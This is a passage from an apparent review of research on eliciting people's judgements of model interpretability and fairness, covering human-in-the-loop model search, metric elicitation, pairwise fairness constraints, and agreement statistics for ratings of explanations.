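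In a test that predicted each group's result from the other 72, the score accounted for about half of the variation. The researchers pooled two kinds of question, assuming the two were equally good measures. Multiplying by confidence is also debatable, because it may add the kind of misplaced confidence seen in the Ms. Pacman experiment to what is otherwise a measure of performance.

Virgolin and colleagues then used their score in genetic programming, a method that starts with random formulas, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats this many times. Their search had two goals, a low prediction error and a high interpretability score. It produced a trade-off front, a set of formulas ranging from the most accurate to the most readable, where any gain on one goal means a loss on the other. On nine of their datasets, the more accurate formulas on the front predicted new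 data significantly better than those from a search that simply minimised size.

This gain in accuracy may have little to do with people's answers. The researchers' explanation is that a score based on four counts distinguishes between more formulas than size does, so more variety survives from one generation to the next. They judged the readability of the results by looking at examples themselves. *GESR* (2026), a method for symbolic regression, still measures the complexity of its formulas by size, counting their components.

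### Searching for a model by response time

A formula fitted to one survey may not work well for other tasks. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. The researchers therefore tested models on people while searching for an interpretable one. Because testing a model on people takes more time and money than training one, they first trained many models, then tried to find the best with as few human tests as possible.

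They first set a minimum accuracy and discarded every model below it. The minimum was 95% for a dataset on whether mushrooms are edible, where the best decision trees reached 100%, and 80% for census data on who earns more than $50,000 a year, where the best trees reached 83%. They produced 500 different trees for each dataset by randomly varying training settings such as the maximum depth. Since every remaining tree was accurate enough, they could choose among them largely on interpretability.

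The measure of interpretability was the speed of forward simulation. For a case x and a model M, the human-interpretability score is

HIS(x, M) = maximum time − average response time for x and M

or zero if the average is longer than the maximum. The maximum is a generous limit that excludes outliers. Such a limit is useful because a few people may take extremely long. Slack and colleagues found that working through a small neural network by hand sometimes took more than 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 seconds, a tree that took people 25 seconds on one case would score 35 for that case. The tree's overall score is its average over a sample of cases.

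After testing one tree, the researchers had to estimate the scores of the other 499. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from the known values of similar items. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger for items unlike anything tested so far. The researchers counted two trees as similar if both gave similar importance to the same features of the data. Trees that used the same features to the same extent would therefore count as similar even if their shapes differed.

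To choose the next tree, the program subtracts the uncertainty from each tree's predicted response time and selects the tree with the lowest result. Suppose one tree has a predicted time of 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has a predicted time of 26 seconds with an uncertainty of 9. The results are 20 and 17, so people test the second tree next. Its predicted time is longer, but it has a better chance of turning out to be very fast. Their answers then improve the predictions for all the remaining trees, and the program chooses again.

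For large neural networks, people were to work through a local imitation instead of the network itself. The imitation was a small tree that had to match at least 90% of the network's outputs on nearby cases not used to fit it. If the network gave nearly the same output for all the nearby cases, the case received the maximum score because there was nothing to explain. A network's score would therefore measure how readable its local imitations are, and these could still differ from the network on up to a tenth of the nearby cases.

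Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations with four proxies for interpretability: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it used, the average length of the path from the first question to the answer, and the average number of different features on that path. They treated each proxy in turn as the true measure and tested the effect of optimising one of the others instead. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked far down by another. Calculating the right measure on a small number of cases could identify better models than calculating the wrong one on 1,000. With the right measure, ten rounds of their search found better models than ten random picks.

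These results support asking people, provided that their response times are a reasonably clean measurement. In the simulations, the value for each case was exact, and the only error came from the small number of cases. Real response times also vary with the person and the moment.

The researchers ran a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested two trees, one with paths of medium length and one with long paths. The average response times were 31.6 seconds for the first tree, from 33 people, and 30.9 seconds for the second, from 24 people. The standard errors were 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the researchers could not tell which tree was faster. The medians were in the opposite order, with the first tree lower. Judging by the spread of the times, they would have needed more than 400 people per tree to measure the difference with a standard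 error of one second. A full search would have cost around $1,000 even with groups as small as the pilot's, and the researchers stopped using crowdworkers.

They then recruited machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data, who answered eight questions about each tree. Keeping the same group for all ten rounds of a search removed much of the variation between people. Response times fell as the search went on. Although the program had no access to any of these proxies, the search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features on the census data.

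Lage and colleagues concluded that different notions of interpretability matter for different datasets. This is plausible, but they ran only one search per dataset, each with a handful of people, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. A second search on the same data might have ended with a different kind of tree. Practice could also have made people faster, although a single volunteer who took the same quiz ten times improved by only about two seconds. At the end, people also tried the trees that scored best on the proxies, and took about as long as they did with the trees the search had found. The human tests therefore did no better than the right proxy, but the researchers could not have known in advance which proxy was right for each dataset.

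### ML-PIE, a search guided by one person's clicks

Picking one of two items with a click takes people far less effort than forward simulation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes preferential Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to these pairwise choices instead of to response times. The method assumes that each item has a hidden value and that people usually choose the item with the higher value. It then selects the pair that should be most informative to show next.

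*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea to find formulas for individual users. Its system, ML-PIE, runs a genetic-programming search while the user compares two formulas at a time and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A neural network learns from the clicks to estimate interpretability, and the search optimizes both that estimate and accuracy. Because the formulas change in response to the clicks, the user spends little time judging formulas that the search would never have produced.

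The network receives six facts about each formula, but not the formula itself: its size, the number of operations, the number of non-arithmetic operations, the length of the longest chain of nested non-arithmetic operations, the number of constants and the number of different variables. Training raises the score of the formula the user clicked and lowers the score of the other. Only the order of the scores is meaningful, so this is a ranking network.

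ML-PIE chooses what to ask by running the network ten times on each formula, with a random part of the network switched off each time. It uses the spread of the ten scores to measure uncertainty and asks the user about the formulas with the widest spread. In a test with an artificial user who always agreed with the 2020 interpretability formula, the network learned the user's ranking faster from these formulas than from random ones.

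Searches guided by people often begin slowly because the program starts with no information about them. To address this, Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*, trained their program on simulated users before it adjusted a virtual-reality keyboard for real ones. They could base the simulated users on well-established laws of pointing and typing, whereas ML-PIE had only the 2020 formula. Before the user's first click, ML-PIE's network was trained on 100 random formulas scored with the 2020 formula.

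Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden tried ML-PIE. They completed 49 runs on Boston house-value data and 45 on German credit-approval data, each taking roughly ten minutes. Because each student saw different pairs, the researchers compared the trained networks rather than the answers. They had every network rank about 9,000 formulas and measured the distance between rankings on a scale where 0 means the same order, 1 is the average for random orders and 1.5 means the reverse order. Swapping two neighbours in a list of ten gives a distance of 0.06.

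Two students' rankings were, on average, about 0.13 apart. The students' rankings were about 0.2 from the 2020 formula's and about 0.25 from a ranking by plain size. A few pairs of students were much further apart than average. Virgolin and colleagues concluded that students mostly shared one notion of interpretability but that some disagreed enough to justify a personal score.

The design could have made the rankings more similar, because all the networks used the same six facts and were trained on scores from the same formula before being trained on anyone's answers. This initial training might also explain why the students' rankings were closer to the 2020 formula than to size. Training networks on random clicks would show how much similarity remains when there are no opinions to learn.

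The screen may also have increased the students' agreement. It printed each formula's size underneath, so a student might see "Size: 19" next to "Size: 6". Tired or uncertain students could all have clicked on the smaller number without reading either formula. The students can't have relied on size alone, since their rankings were closer to one another than to a ranking by size. A statistical correction like the one for screen position couldn't separate the label's effect from the effect of size itself, because the printed number always matched the formula's real size. The researcher would have to hide the number from some of the students.

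A more serious limitation is that the students did not know what the variables meant. ML-PIE showed them short formulas such as x11 − x0, but whether this makes sense as a rule for granting credit depends on what x11 and x0 are. The German data include the applicant's sex and the Boston data include a variable about race, so a student could have approved of a formula without realising that it used one of them. A loan officer who knew the variables might have rejected the same formula. The students judged how easy the formulas were to read as mathematics, which is only part of understanding a credit model.

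After each run, the students compared formulas from their own search with formulas of similar accuracy from searches guided by the 2020 formula or by size, without knowing which search had produced each one. They had no clear preference among the simpler formulas, which were halfway along the trade-off front. For more complex formulas, the margins were as follows:

| ML-PIE compared with | Boston housing | German credit |
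|---|---|---|
| The 2020 formula | ML-PIE ahead by almost 15 percentage points | ML-PIE ahead by 10 points |
| Plain size | ML-PIE ahead by 20 points | Size ahead by about 7 points |

On the German data, students slightly preferred the formulas from the simplest method to those tailored to them. Virgolin and colleagues point out that even the more complex German formulas were mostly additions and subtractions. If no formula contains a logarithm, a score that penalises logarithms adds nothing to a measure of size. Personal scores also made the formulas slightly less accurate, probably because the network's estimates were noisy and kept changing during the search. Virgolin and colleagues called the preference for ML-PIE marginal and expected it to grow if domain experts took part and the network was given information about what the variables meant.

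A neural network is also an odd choice here, because the user can't read it to see what it has learned about them. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews searches that instead represent a user's preferences as a decision tree or a set of rules. These are readable, but some limit what the score can express. One method replaced its tree with a large collection of trees to choose informative questions, but lost interpretability.

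### Personalised models and explanations since 2025

To get a range of models to choose from, Lage and colleagues collected accurate trees by randomly varying the training settings. Algorithms can now calculate or estimate the whole set of nearly equally accurate models for decision trees, additive models and points-based risk scores, according to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025). Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

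In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) let people choose from such a set. They trained 92 additive models to predict demand for rental bicycles. An additive model has a curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day, and its prediction is based on the sum of the values on those curves. The models differed in how many inputs they used, how smooth their curves were and how many combinations of two inputs they included, but all were similarly accurate. The 108 participants, who had management experience, played managers of a bicycle company and rated how well models helped to produce insights.

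For 53 participants, a program used the ratings to choose a model. Using Thompson sampling, it repeatedly made a plausible guess at the person's tastes and showed a model that would suit them if the guess was right. The other 55 received a random model. Everyone then wrote five business insights from their final model.

The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, slightly more than the average of about 40 they would have received if the program had handed out the 92 models at random. Rosenberger and colleagues take the 44 as a sign that people's needs are diverse, but the ratings are better evidence, because individuals tended to rate models with a particular setting consistently high or consistently low, and different people favoured different settings.

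Personalisation made no significant difference. The insights averaged 1.82 points out of 6 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, and the two groups found their models about equally useful and easy to use. Perhaps all 92 models were easy enough, with at most five inputs each. Many of the insights merely described the curves, so the task may also have been too shallow to reveal a difference. Either way, people can have consistent preferences among models without working any better with the ones they prefer.

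Another method personalises the explanation without changing the model. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) starts with a neural network and generates if-then rules that agree with its outputs on every matching case in the data. Dozens of rules may apply to a single decision. The user ranks a few of them, and a program infers how much weight the user gives to each feature a rule mentions, the rule's length and two measures of how well the data support it. The program then ranks all the rules by the weighted sum.

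A short ranking is compatible with many sets of weights. One of the methods that Greco and colleagues tested draws 10,000 compatible sets at random and averages them. They suggest that ranking 7 to 12 rules balances accuracy and effort well. This figure comes only from simulated users whose preferences were weighted sums, the form the program assumes. The simulations can show how many answers the program needs if people's preferences take that form, but they can't show whether real preferences do.

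In one simulated example, a network had classified a tumour as benign. The user ranked ten rules, and the program correctly identified the user's five favourites among all the rules that applied, including two the user had not ranked. It was much less accurate about the weights behind these preferences. The user's highest true weight was for brevity, at 0.157, but the program estimated it as zero. The program also gave one measure of support a weight of 0.180, when the true weight was 0.003. Greco and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because that measure tends to rise and fall with another one that the user did care about. The ranking contained little information about brevity because the rules were nearly all the same length.

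This matters if anyone uses the weights for more than ranking similar rules. A designer who read them as the user's reasons would conclude that length was unimportant and might offer rules twice as long. To estimate the weights themselves, the program would need comparisons in which length and support varied separately. Metric elicitation, a method from fairness research, deliberately chooses such comparisons and narrows down a person's weights by binary search.

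Another option is to skip learning a score and let the user choose. *rEGGression* (2025) does this with an interactive tool for exploring alternative formulas from several symbolic-regression programs. The user may know what the variables mean and can reject a formula for reasons that counting its parts would not capture.

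## What research on fairness preferences offers

People can often choose between two explanations without being able to state the rule behind their choice. Similarly, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) say in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people often cannot explain their idea of fairness but can point to particular cases that are fair or unfair. Their example is the tennis player James Blake, who objected when an umpire penalised Serena Williams in the 2018 US Open final. Blake recalled saying worse and not being penalised, a comparison he could make without a general theory of fair umpiring.

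A computer needs a formula for fairness, and the standard ones conflict. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay, a lender that approves exactly those people satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. Researchers have therefore used people's judgements about particular models or applicants to try to infer what they want.

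### Metric elicitation

Metric elicitation assumes that a person compares models as if using a formula with unknown weights. A program shows the person pairs of classifiers (models that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse") and estimates the weights from the person's choices. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) gives an algorithm for the simplest case, in which only one weight is unknown.

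Suppose that 20 of a lender's 100 applicants would default. The lender can make two kinds of mistake, and the loan manager's formula is

cost = w × bad loans + (1 − w) × good applicants refused

If w is 0.8, approving a loan that won't be repaid is four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. The manager has never thought in these terms and couldn't name a value for w, so the program starts with five possible values. It finds the best classifier for each by changing how high the predicted chance of repayment must be to approve a loan.

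| Possible value of w | Bad loans | Good applicants refused | Cost to a manager whose w is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 1 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 14 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 |

The manager sees only the numbers of bad loans and refusals, for two neighbouring classifiers at a time. Four comparisons show that the manager prefers the classifier for 0.75 to those on either side of it, so w must lie between 0.5 and 1. The program then divides this range into quarters and repeats the comparisons. The new classifiers, for 0.625 and 0.875, make 8 and 3 bad loans and refuse 7 and 23 good applicants. Under the manager's weighting, their errors total 7.8 and 7.0, both higher than the total for the 0.75 classifier, so the range shrinks to between 0.625 and 0.875. The manager therefore thinks a bad loan is between 1.7 and 7 times as bad as a wrongful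 refusal.

Hiranandani's algorithm takes four comparisons per halving, or at most three in the version for real users. An ordinary binary search needs only one question per halving, but the manager would have to say whether a guess for w was too high or too low. At four comparisons per halving, about 13 more comparisons make the estimate ten times as precise. People will sometimes give the wrong answer when two classifiers are almost equally good, as with the costs of 6.8 and 7.0. The method allows for these errors, but the estimate is then less precise.

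Hiranandani tried the method on ten people, all aged 25 to 28 and most of them with a master's degree or a doctorate. The task was cancer diagnosis rather than fairness. Participants saw charts of how two computer systems had classified 100 patients, and chose the system they would prefer their doctor to use. The search reached the chosen precision after five halvings, which took at most 15 comparisons. Each person then made 15 more choices between randomly selected systems. The estimated formula matched all of these choices for three people, more than 85% for six others, and 73% for the remaining person.

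In interviews, all ten people said that missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm, but none could say with confidence how much worse. Their estimates ranged from 1.8 to 31 times as bad, and six of them said six or seven times.

The study had no baseline for these matches, as Hiranandani acknowledges, but a rough one follows from assuming that the random pairs differed equally in every direction. A formula that treated both mistakes as equally bad would then agree with a seven-to-one formula on about 80% of the pairs, and always choosing the system that missed fewer cancers would agree with it on about 95%. Most participants said they had preferred systems with fewer missed cancers. The matches are therefore good evidence that people cared more about missed cancers, but weak evidence for the exact weights.

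Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness. Their formula is

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted error rates + λ × weighted gaps between groups

Each kind of mistake has its own weight, as does the gap in error rates between each pair of groups, while λ (lambda) sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The program begins with models that have the same error rates for every group, so choices between them depend only on the weights for mistakes. It then finds the weights for the gaps, and finally λ. Suppose one model makes mistakes on 12% of applicants, with a gap of 10 percentage points between men and women, and another makes mistakes on 15%, with a gap of 2 points. If all mistakes count equally, someone who prefers the second model must have a λ above 0.27.

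The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that an expert, a committee or all the users of an online service could provide the answers. The users' engagement with two versions would be treated as their choice between them. Engagement seems a poor substitute for a judgement of fairness, since users would rarely know either version's error rates.

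A weighted sum also implies that a gap of ten points is twice as bad as a gap of five. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, developed a version that can handle squared gaps, which would make the larger gap four times as bad. They tested it on simulated judges.

Other methods ask people about the goals directly. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, caution that simply asking people to assign weights has poor test-retest reliability, so the same person may give different weights the next time. They propose that policy-makers compare goals two at a time and rate, from one to nine, how much more important one is than the other. A program can then check whether the ratings are consistent. For example, someone who rates profit as three times as important as equal approval rates, and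 equal approval rates as twice as important as equal error rates, should rate profit as six times as important as equal error rates. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) instead infers each person's weights for several definitions of fairness from their seven-point ratings of a system's fairness.

### Pairwise judgements about individuals

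Jung and colleagues ask people to judge fairness in specific cases instead of defining it with a formula. A judge sees two people, A and B, and says whether the model must treat them the same, must treat A at least as well as B, must treat B at least as well as A, or may treat them differently. These answers become constraints, and a program looks for the most accurate model that satisfies them.

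Respecting every constraint exactly could make the model very inaccurate, so the researchers added two tolerances. The first, γ (gamma), is how far one person's chance of a good outcome may fall below the other's before the gap counts as a violation. The second, η (eta), limits the average violation beyond γ, with each constraint weighted by the share of judges who asked for it.

Suppose a model's approval probabilities are 50% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 90% for Carl. Half the judges want the model to treat Ana at least as well as Ben, and 70% want it to treat her at least as well as Carl. If γ is 0.1, subtracting it from the differences of 0.3 and 0.4 leaves violations of 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying each violation by the share of judges gives 0.10 and 0.21. Three people form six ordered pairs, so the average is 0.31/6, or about 0.052, and the model would fail if η were 0.05. If η were zero, no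 difference that violated a judge's constraint could exceed γ, however few judges had asked for that constraint.

Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the model with the lowest total of errors and penalties, and the second raises the penalties for constraints that that model still violates. The final result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

The researchers tried this with 43 undergraduates, using the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether a model predicting reoffending should treat the two equally. The students saw details such as age, race and previous offences, but not whether either person later reoffended.

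Without constraints, the most accurate model was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' constraints could be satisfied with little loss of accuracy. Others were so demanding that the only way to make the model fairer by that student's standard was to mix in more random guessing. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. When γ was 0.3, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points even among students who had each chosen about 16 constraints. The researchers estimate that about a quarter of the students' 1,432 constraints accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. They warn against drawing policy conclusions because the students were not affected by COMPAS.

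Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, use judgements about who is equally deserving. Their program gives every person new coordinates, placing people judged equally deserving close together, and an ordinary model then learns from these coordinates. In their method, γ is a weight that balances the judgements against similarities in the original data. Raising it gives the judgements more influence, whereas raising γ in Jung and colleagues' method loosens the constraints.

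This method doesn't need a judgement on every pair. In one simulation of university admissions, the program had judgements on 5,538 of the 360,000 possible pairs among 600 applicants. Those judgements came from another program that already adjusted for one group's inflated test scores, so the simulation doesn't show how well human judges would do.

People from different groups can be hard to compare. Successful researchers in programming languages, for example, usually have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning. Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking people within each field and treating the top tenth of one field as equal to the top tenth of the other.

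### Picking a model and negotiating a metric

People can also reveal a preference by picking a whole model. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which laypeople said which of two models was more discriminatory, or chose among three models that each followed a different fairness metric. The researchers who ran those studies inferred each person's preferred metric from the model they chose.

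This is easy for participants, but Luo and colleagues warn that it hides the metrics from them, so their choices may not reflect their real views. Someone who picks a lending model that approves equal shares of men and women may care about equal approval rates, or may only have noticed that the model approves more people. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) objects more broadly that current methods limit people to existing metrics, even when they can choose a metric directly.

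Luo and colleagues tried the EARN process (explain, ask, review and negotiate) with 18 people who had no background in AI and who judged a credit-rating model. In individual sessions, an interactive tool explained eight metrics and let participants examine the cases behind each result. Participants ranked their three favourite metrics, said how much unfairness they would accept and gave their reasons. They then met in teams, reviewed the definitions and negotiated a metric that everyone could accept, either an existing one or one they defined themselves.

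A negotiated metric is a group decision, useful to a lender that can build only one model. It is weaker evidence of what people think than their individual rankings from before the meeting, because the negotiated result may depend on who argued most persuasively. Meetings are also hard to scale up. *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (2023) notes the difficulty of bringing diverse stakeholders together in one place.

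### A study of 26 people without AI expertise

In *I think this is fair* (2025), Luo, Nakao and colleagues asked laypeople to make the decisions that AI experts usually make. Participants looked at a model that rated 200 people's credit as good or bad. They chose which of 20 features, such as age or job, mattered for assessing fairness, and ranked them. For each feature, they then chose or invented a metric and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. Finally, they could change their ranking. Sessions averaged nearly two hours.

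AI experts who use this dataset often check only age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The 26 people in the main analysis chose about six features each, and together chose 19 of the 20. Fifteen chose the feature recording whether an applicant had a telephone, which one participant called "nonsense" as a data point.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, and one chose four metrics for four features. The most popular metric, chosen 31 times, was counterfactual fairness, which requires the model's output to stay the same if only one feature of a person changes. Participants used metrics of their own 28 times, most of which combined existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, although it is among the metrics experts use most.

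They were also strict. For counterfactual fairness on age, for instance, the average tolerance was 6%, while experts commonly allow differences of 10% or 20%. The numbers should be treated with some caution, because nine participants said that the metrics and terms took considerable time and effort to understand, and a person who answered 6% may have meant only that the difference should be small.

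Ten people changed their priorities at the end, mostly in small ways, such as moving one feature up or down near the top of the list. The researcher had just told them that metrics could conflict and invited them to rank the features again, which may have encouraged changes. Participants had also spent almost an hour learning about metrics since their first ranking, so their views may have become better informed rather than fluctuating at random. To distinguish learning from random fluctuation, a researcher could ask some people to repeat the ranking after a break without learning anything new.

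The available choices probably mattered too. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment, in which people chose from three group metrics and kept the same preference across different features. In the credit study, people had eight metrics and could invent another, and most switched. The two studies also covered different topics, so the number of choices may not fully explain the difference.

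### How far the methods transfer to explanations

None of these studies applied its method to explanations, and Hiranandani explicitly excludes metrics that depend on interpretability. Any conclusion about explanations is therefore an inference from the methods.

Metric elicitation works partly because it describes classifiers by a known set of quantities, their error rates. Anyone with test data can calculate how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, and the program can produce a classifier with the trade-off needed for a question. Researchers have not agreed on a set of quantities for describing interpretability. ML-PIE, for example, used six facts about each formula, but none about what its variables meant.

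When a model of people's preferences omits a factor that affects their choices, the omission may not be obvious from the result. Suppose a program tries to learn how people weigh an explanation's length against its number of technical terms, but they choose whichever explanation matches their expectations. The program will still return a weight. That weight could predict their later choices poorly, or it could predict them well as long as the expected explanations also happen to be short.

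The method looks more promising for models whose parts are easy to count. In Lage and colleagues' rule sets, one new concept slowed people down about as much as six extra lines. A program could vary the two separately to find out how many extra lines a person would accept to avoid one new concept. Researchers could then check that number against the response times, which is the kind of comparison the cancer study lacked. An answer of two, for example, would mean that people's preferences differed from their performance.

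Even then, a weighted sum could be the wrong formula. If length has a single fixed weight and nothing else changes, the best explanation must be either the shortest or the longest. People may well prefer a length in between, with enough detail to be useful but not so much that they lose track. A squared term, as in the quadratic version of metric elicitation, could represent this preference.

Lahoti and colleagues' solution for groups that are hard to compare works less well for explanations. A researcher could rank heatmaps and sentences separately, then treat the top tenth of each as equally clear. There may be a moral reason to assume that the top tenths of two groups of people are equally deserving, but no such reason applies to heatmaps and sentences. Every heatmap in a study might also be confusing.

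People's judgements of fairness and interpretability are both unstable. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (2020) cites research in which people reversed their preferences when the context changed, and proposes comparing what crowdworkers say they want with what they choose when the decision affects them. Buçinca and colleagues' participants similarly preferred one kind of explanation when predicting an AI's answers and another when making decisions with its help. In both fields, a program that treats every inconsistency as random noise could average away a real difference between two situations.

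Who is asked can also determine the result. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped 837 people by their preferences among metrics for a job-matching system. The majority clearly favoured performance metrics such as precision, while smaller groups favoured fairness metrics. A simple vote would have discarded the minority's concern, although minorities may have the most to lose from an unfair system. A vote on explanations could likewise discard the concerns of refused loan applicants if loan officers outnumber them on the panel.

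Some people disagree with the question a study asks. Luo and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people but left four out of the main analysis because they thought a fair model was one that used the right information to judge whether people could afford a loan, while the study was about whether outcomes were fair. Leaving them out kept the analysis consistent but also removed people who might have rejected every metric on the list. Likewise, someone asked to choose between two explanations of a loan refusal might reject both because they want to know how to get a loan next time.

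The most important difference is in what would make a judgement wrong. Lahoti and colleagues quote an influential definition of individual fairness that relies on a measure of similarity "agreed upon by the society". On this view, people's judgements partly determine what is fair. Jung and colleagues also mention a philosophical theory on which people perceive moral facts, so a judgement of fairness could be mistaken. Even then, no experiment on the model could show whether it was. If a student wants two defendants treated equally and only one of them later reoffends, the student has not necessarily made a mistake about fairness.

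Whether an explanation reveals how a model works can be tested directly. In the loan example, the lender could raise the income in the refused application, run the model again and see that it still refused. The people judging the explanation can't settle this by negotiating, because their opinions don't determine what the model does. They have some authority over whether they find an explanation clear, although the studies of misplaced confidence suggest that they can be wrong about how well they understand it.

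Jung and colleagues' method suggests a way to keep these questions separate. They asked students only which defendants deserved equal treatment, and used data to predict reoffending. A researcher studying explanations could similarly check each one against the model, reject those below a minimum level of faithfulness, and then ask people to choose among the rest. In the loan example, the researcher would reject the short explanation before anyone else saw it. The researcher would still have to choose a measure of faithfulness and a minimum level, and a different measure might reject different explanations.

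## Whether judgements hold for other people

A lender that has rejected every inaccurate explanation might ask 20 people which of the remaining ones is clearest, then send that one to thousands of refused applicants. This makes sense only if people largely agree. The students who used ML-PIE ended up with similar rankings of formulas. But in Lage and colleagues' pilot with crowdworkers, response times varied so much between people that 57 participants were too few to show which of two trees people responded to faster. Two recent studies measured agreement on written explanations directly and found very little.

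### Kappa, alpha and W

Two people who choose at random between two explanations agree half the time, so the raw rate of agreement can be misleading. Agreement statistics correct for chance in different ways.

Fleiss' kappa is for answers that fall into categories, such as a choice between A and B:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two people picked at random give the same answer about the same item. Chance agreement is how often they would do so if their answers had nothing to do with the item. If observed agreement is 70% and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.4. Kappa is 1 when everyone always agrees, 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

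Krippendorff's alpha has the same 0 and 1, but it also works for ratings and for studies in which each person judges only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For ratings, researchers often measure disagreement by the squared difference, so a 2 and a 5 count nine times as much as a 2 and a 3. Suppose the average squared difference is 1.8 between two ratings of the same explanation and 2.0 between any two ratings in the study. Alpha is then 1 − 1.8/2.0 = 0.1, because two people who rated the same explanation agreed only slightly more than two people who rated different ones. Alpha can also be low because the items are alike. If ten explanations are equally good and everyone gives each of them a 3 or a 4, alpha will be close to zero even though nobody disagrees by more than a point.

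Kendall's W is for rankings in which every judge puts the same items in order. It adds up the ranks that each item received and compares the spread of the totals with the largest possible spread. With m judges and n items,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total and the average total. Suppose three judges rank three explanations, and the totals are 4, 6 and 8. S is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so W is 96/216, or 0.44. If all three judges had used the same order, W would be 1. If the totals had been equal, it would be 0. Unlike the zero of kappa or alpha, this zero is not the level expected by chance. Judges who rank at random produce an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three judges, so 0.44 is weak evidence of agreement.

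When people have judged different sets of items, a researcher can compare two people at a time with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that both people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

### Ratings of film recommendations

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of film recommendations. The recommender followed paths through a network of facts, for example from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, to the drama genre and then to *Dark Water*. A language model then wrote short explanations of the recommendations. The researchers varied the information in its instructions to produce 18 kinds of explanation, and tested five of them on 216 people.

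Each participant saw eight explanations of one kind and rated six statements about each, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation," on a five-point scale. On average, 17.3 people rated each explanation. Alpha, which measures agreement among raters, ranged from 0.043 to 0.111 across the kinds of explanation, below the 0.67 that Wardatzky and colleagues give as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The average tau between two participants, which measures how similarly they ordered the explanations, ranged from 0.077 to 0.240. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.240 means that two people put 62% of pairs in the same order.

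Tau also varied widely between pairs of participants, with a standard deviation of 0.67. Some of that variation may come from the design, because two participants who saw the same kind of explanation had only about three explanations in common. The low alphas are harder to dismiss, because people's ratings of the same explanation were far apart, though alpha may also have been lowered because the 20 explanations of each kind were fairly similar. For the kind that divided people most, the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.3 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart.

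Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 language models rate the explanations too. Each model received the same six statements and an instruction to imagine looking for a film on a Friday evening. The average ratings were as follows:

| What the writing model was given, besides the film's title | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No facts about the user or the recommender, but told to write for a layperson and make the system transparent | 3.63 | 3.55 |
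| The user's viewing history, with the same two instructions | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| The user's viewing history, and told to write for a layperson | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The user's viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path the recommender had followed | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave their highest average rating to explanations that could not have been accurate. The model that wrote them had no facts about the user, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Both people and models gave their lowest ratings to the only kind of explanation in the table that used the recommender's actual path. The participants were judging recommendations for somebody else, and they might have noticed an invented viewing history if it had been presented as their own. Both people and models also tended to give higher ratings to explanations that were longer and harder to read.

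The models did not agree well with one another either. Alpha never reached 0.67 for any kind of explanation or any statement. Yet the average tau between two models was 0.66, so they put the explanations in fairly similar orders. The two measures differ because some models gave higher ratings than others. If one judge rates three explanations 2, 3 and 4 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, they agree perfectly on the order, but alpha counts every rating as a disagreement. Large open models agreed best, with an alpha of 0.213, compared with 0.054 for the three proprietary models and 0.025 for small open ones.

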